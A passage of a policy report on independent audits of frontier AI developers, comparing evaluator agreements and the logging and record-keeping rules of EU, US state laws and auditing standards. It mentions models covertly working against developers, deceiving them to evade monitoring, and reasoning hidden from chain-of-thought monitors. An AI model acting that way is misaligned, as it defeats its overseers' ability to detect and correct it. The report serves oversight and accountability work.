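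| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic and Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | An early arrangement, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR has |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
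| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

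Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives an evaluator the most freedom of the seven. It is also an exception within Anthropic's three-tier system, where METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

Payment arrangements also differ. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. METR takes no payment for such assessments but accepts free credits for using developers'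 models.

None of OpenAI's four agreements has an evaluator check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluation teams in many cases.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, almost any evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality even if its real objection was that a finding was unfavourable.

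### When staff tell the auditor something

Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal attestation (a company statement, not a hardware attestation) or its own evidence before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI declines to provide the attestation, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team ran the server repair test ten times and kept the best result. Apollo can look for the other nine runs in billing records or container logs, and publish if it finds them. If it finds nothing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI can confirm it, deny it or decline to answer. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that Apollo asked a question but may not learn what it was.

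The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, and an accusation carries more weight in an auditor's report than in conversation. But asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. If OpenAI approved 20 people for interviews and only three of them worked on that test, it could quickly guess who the source was.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees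 tell auditors what the auditors are missing.

OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can disclose a refused attestation, which is a real safeguard, though it protects the report more than the engineer.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers heightened these concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with that person to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

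Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. According to the researchers' letter, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

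OpenAI said in its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. It may have had good grounds for the firings, but its remaining employees still have to decide how openly to talk to an auditor, knowing that a colleague lost his job after doing so and says he was never told what he did wrong.

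A written record of what employees may share, and what they did share, would protect both them and the developer. Korbak could have pointed to an approved list, and OpenAI could have pointed to the message that violated it. Chats that delete themselves deprive both sides of that evidence. The auditor or an outside custodian should hold the record of confidential conversations, because a developer could use it to identify whistleblowers.

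### A secret that auditors also need

The researchers say they warned OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand. If a model could reason at length without writing anything down, its raw chain of thought would be much weaker evidence. METR relied partly on information about model designs when it judged that current reasoning text deserves some trust, but Anthropic's agreement does not allow METR access to information about model architecture.

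Anthropic's reason is that such information is at high risk of leaking. A design that took years to develop may fit on a few pages, and an evaluator who has read them will still remember them when visiting a rival. But an auditor does not need every detail. In a statement signed by a named executive, the developer could say how many steps of reasoning the model can carry out without writing them down, and it could tell the auditor whenever that number rises. It could also let one specialist, who agrees not to work for a competitor for a time, check the statement against the design.

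## What laws and standards require of logs and audit evidence

A law binds a developer even if the developer lets its access agreement with an auditor expire. Legislators could therefore decide how long a developer must keep records such as transcripts, who can demand them, and whether they must be protected from the developer's own engineers. The laws in force or due by 2028 partly settle the first two questions but barely address the third.

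### High-risk systems in the EU

Providers of systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must ensure that the systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, explains that the logs should help to detect new risks, let the provider follow the product after release and let customers monitor its operation.

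The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems must determine for themselves which events are relevant.

The logging duty was due to apply from August 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, the duty now applies from 2 August 2028.

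Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks and similar institutions instead keep them under the record-keeping rules of financial services law. According to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, companies that use a system must also keep the logs they hold for at least six months, and the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

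Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant on 14 April 2028, and she learns in November that it may have treated women unfairly. The provider could lawfully have deleted the log in October, unless another law or the system's purpose required keeping it longer. The documentation would still show how the provider meant the system to work, but not how the system handled her application.

National authorities can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request, but a private auditor has no such right and needs a contract. Before a system goes on sale, either the provider or an outside certifier (a notified body) assesses compliance, depending on the type of system.

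Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so a provider could keep them in a file that any of its engineers can edit. They argue that logs would have real value as evidence only at grade 2 on their scale, which requires signed entries and an outside witness.

Even a complete log of a system's activity may not show why something went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log could show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether she had been given the information or authority to object.

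### The unfinished logging standards

The Act leaves the technical details to standards. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but few are likely to give up that advantage.

Two forthcoming standards cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out how to log events in AI systems, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard was still a final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that publication was planned for that year. The European standard is due to be published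 on 30 May 2027. If it is published then, providers of recruitment software will have about six months to adapt before the law applies to them.

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for voting uses all three when it deals with the integrity of logs:

- An organisation *shall* identify its requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality.
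- It *should* record entries in a way that preserves the integrity of the data over time.
- Logging *can* include a check that nobody has tampered with the data.

A company could therefore comply with these clauses by writing down that its logs need little protection, if no other rule required more. The draft is stricter about documentation. Where applicable, the company must explain how accurate its timestamps are, how long it keeps data and what happens when the log runs out of memory. An auditor could use that last item to judge whether a gap in a log has an innocent explanation.

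According to VDE, the draft lets an organisation decide under its own governance rules who may read, write or delete logs. A third party may have access only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store the logs securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. These conditions are sensible for confidential data, but an auditor should agree beforehand that it may keep the hashes after deleting the logs.

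The draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has a better retention rule. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and establish its cause. For software that might miss a tumour, this could mean years instead of six months. The draft also interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market. Auditors currently lack a link between a record and a model version, and this interpretation comes close to requiring one.

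The draft also has a clause on log protection. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so an unaltered log that left out half the events would still fail this definition.

### General-purpose models in the EU

None of these logging duties applies to transcript 217, because "Model-5" is a general-purpose model and the transcript comes from a test the developer ran before release. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe the developer's evaluations and their results. A description and a table of scores would probably be enough, so the developer would not necessarily have to keep the 500 transcripts the scores are based on.

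The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model through a remote interface or other technical means, obtain source code and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

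The word "incomplete" matters most for a developer that ran an evaluation ten times and reported only the best result. Whether that report is incomplete depends on what the Commission requested. If the Commission asks for "the results of the server repair test", the developer might argue that one set of results is a complete answer. If the Commission asks for every run of that test between two dates, including abandoned runs, the other nine sets are clearly missing. The Commission can't use this power to recover transcripts that the developer has already deleted.

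Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models, to the versions with the fewest safety measures, and to the models' chains of thought where available. They also agree to keep documentation for ten years after a model's release. Evaluators get access to the model but not to the developer's old records, so this access is of little use for finding out what happened on 14 April.

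### Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the Act's safety rules, including its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

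The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can't exclude a whole category of records by leaving it out of a contract, as it can under the voluntary agreements. But to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal.

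A strict version of those restrictions would make forgery harder to detect. A ban on notes could stop the auditor from writing down even a transcript's 64-character hash. The state agency that administers the Act could reasonably advise companies to always let auditors keep hashes, and to add salts when hashing short records.

The Act requires the company to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. It does not require the company to keep the evidence, and nothing in it would prevent the company from deleting the 500 transcripts the day after the auditor signed the report. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so a later reader might learn that the auditor had seen 500 transcripts but be unable to obtain any of them.

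State officials receive a redacted copy of the report. If the company redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. The Hugging Face report has a similar redaction statement, but in Illinois the company writes the description itself.

The Act's best protection against doctored records is probably its ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban is not limited to published statements, so it should cover what a developer tells its auditor. A developer could break it by sending the auditor a score table altered to show 2 dangerous runs instead of 12, if the runs concerned a catastrophic risk such as a model evading its developer's control. An engineer who exported the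 wrong dates by mistake could rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to undergo audits, so embarrassment may deter such a company more than the fine.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The report needs to include only the date, why the event qualifies and a short statement of what happened. The Act does not require the developer to attach logs or to suspend routine log deletion.

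Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to the auditor. This looks like a significant omission after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who said that talking to METR was his job. An employee who knows about nine hidden evaluations has clearer protection when telling the Attorney General about them than when telling the auditor, whose job is to find them.

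In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, making the auditor fully independent in an audit with grade 1 on all three scales leaves the detection rate for the hardest type of fault at zero. Improving only the evidence raises it to 17.4%, though the exact figure depends on values they assumed. Illinois has concentrated on the auditor's independence and access, and has left the evidence as it was.

### California, New York and the White House

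Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws otherwise have much in common, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three require developers to publish a safety framework, issue reports about new models and tell the state about critical incidents.

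California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires developers to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years. These rules create a record of what a developer claimed. An outsider who suspects that a claim is false can still obtain the transcripts only through an employee, a court order or a voluntary agreement.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more with auditors than with logs. SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies that could certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it would not make the developer's logs harder to edit.

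The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to compel a company to hand over records.

### Standards for auditors and investigators

Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not name any. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit and certify how companies manage AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it regulates the auditor's impartiality but not the quality of the evidence.

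The UK government's toolkit for managing AI risks in public bodies, published in September 2026, requires teams to keep logs and to preserve material for later investigations, but it doesn't require either to be tamper-evident. A team could therefore tick the box for preserved logs and lower its official risk score even though the system's operator could still rewrite the logs.

ISO/IEC 27037, published in 2012, gives guidance on identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence to people who investigate computers and other devices. Under the standard, investigators should record who had access to each item, when and why, and verify a copy against its source, typically with a hash. They should also document their work well enough for another specialist to assess or repeat it. An AI auditor could adopt most of these practices immediately.

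The standard applies only once somebody starts collecting evidence, so following it would not reveal a change the developer had made to transcript 217 before then.

### What financial auditors have to check

Financial auditors also depend on records from the company they are auditing. Under the international standard ISA 500, an auditor who uses information the company produced must evaluate whether it is reliable enough. Where necessary, this includes obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete. The American standard, AS 1105, has a similar rule.

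An AI auditor who followed these rules would have to check a sample of scores against the transcripts, and then compare the list of runs with something like the bills for computing time, before reporting that 2 of 500 runs were dangerous. None of the AI laws described above explicitly requires these checks.

AS 1105 also gives auditors a rough ranking of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from within the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. A bill that a cloud provider sends straight to the auditor would therefore outrank the evaluation team's spreadsheet of runs. The standard also ranks original documents above copies, which makes less sense for transcripts, since a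 copy with a matching hash is as good as the original.

Financial auditors in the United States must also keep their working papers for seven years, so that an inspector can later see the evidence behind an auditor's opinion. The Illinois law has no such rule, and a developer can restrict what the auditor keeps. An inspector who doubted an AI audit from 2028 might find little more than the signed report.

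The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" may eventually close some of this gap. In the United States, it usually means the rules for auditing company accounts, but a court or the state agency could decide that it also requires AI auditors to test whether a developer's records are complete. Until one of them does, each auditor has to decide what the phrase requires, and a developer may prefer an auditor who decides that it requires little.

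Even if AI audits had all the rules that financial audits have, a competent forgery could still deceive the auditor. AS 1105 does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and requires extra work only when something suggests that a document may not be genuine. This is reasonable for invoices, because the customer, the bank and the delivery company all have records that could contradict a false one. But a doctored AI transcript may contain nothing suspicious, and there may be no record outside the developer to check it against.

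Financial auditors also have trouble checking their own software. In a review cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's audit regulator found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality.

Legislators could fix the main weakness with a short addition to existing rules, such as a requirement that developers lodge a hash of their evaluation records with an outside witness every day and keep the records for as long as the audit report is kept. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest something similar for New York City's law on bias audits of recruitment software. That law, in force since 2023, defines an independent auditor but sets no standard for the evidence, and they think adding one would take only a modest change to the text.

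### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Which records, and for how long? | Who can demand them? | Must anything protect them from alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs for at least six months; documentation for ten years | National authorities, on a reasoned request | No requirement for tamper-evident logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, including evaluation results for the most capable models; silent on transcripts | The Commission, which can also test the model | Silent, but fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
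| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Documentation for ten years | The Commission; outside evaluators get access to models | Silent on evaluation records |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report for the model's deployment plus five years; silent on logs and transcripts | The auditor, for all materials reasonably necessary; the state, for a redacted report | Silent, but a ban on materially false statements |
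| California SB 53 | Unredacted originals of published documents for five years; silent on logs | The state receives incident reports; no audit duty | Silent, but a ban on materially false statements |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | The state receives incident reports; no audit duty | No requirement for tamper-evident logs |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Events relevant to risk; the company states its own retention policy | Whoever the company's governance rules allow | The company must identify its needs; tamper checks are optional |
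| CEN's prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Logs, kept until the cause of any irreversible harm can be established | Left to the AI Act | Has a clause on log protection |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Silent on the quality of evidence | Left to the certification contract | Silent |
| ISO/IEC 27037 | Evidence that an investigator collects; no fixed period | Silent; depends on the investigator's legal powers | Custody records and verified copies, but only after collection |
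| ISA 500 and AS 1105 | Evidence sufficient to support the auditor's opinion; other rules set retention periods | Left to other auditing rules and the law | Silent, but the auditor must consider whether company information is accurate and complete |
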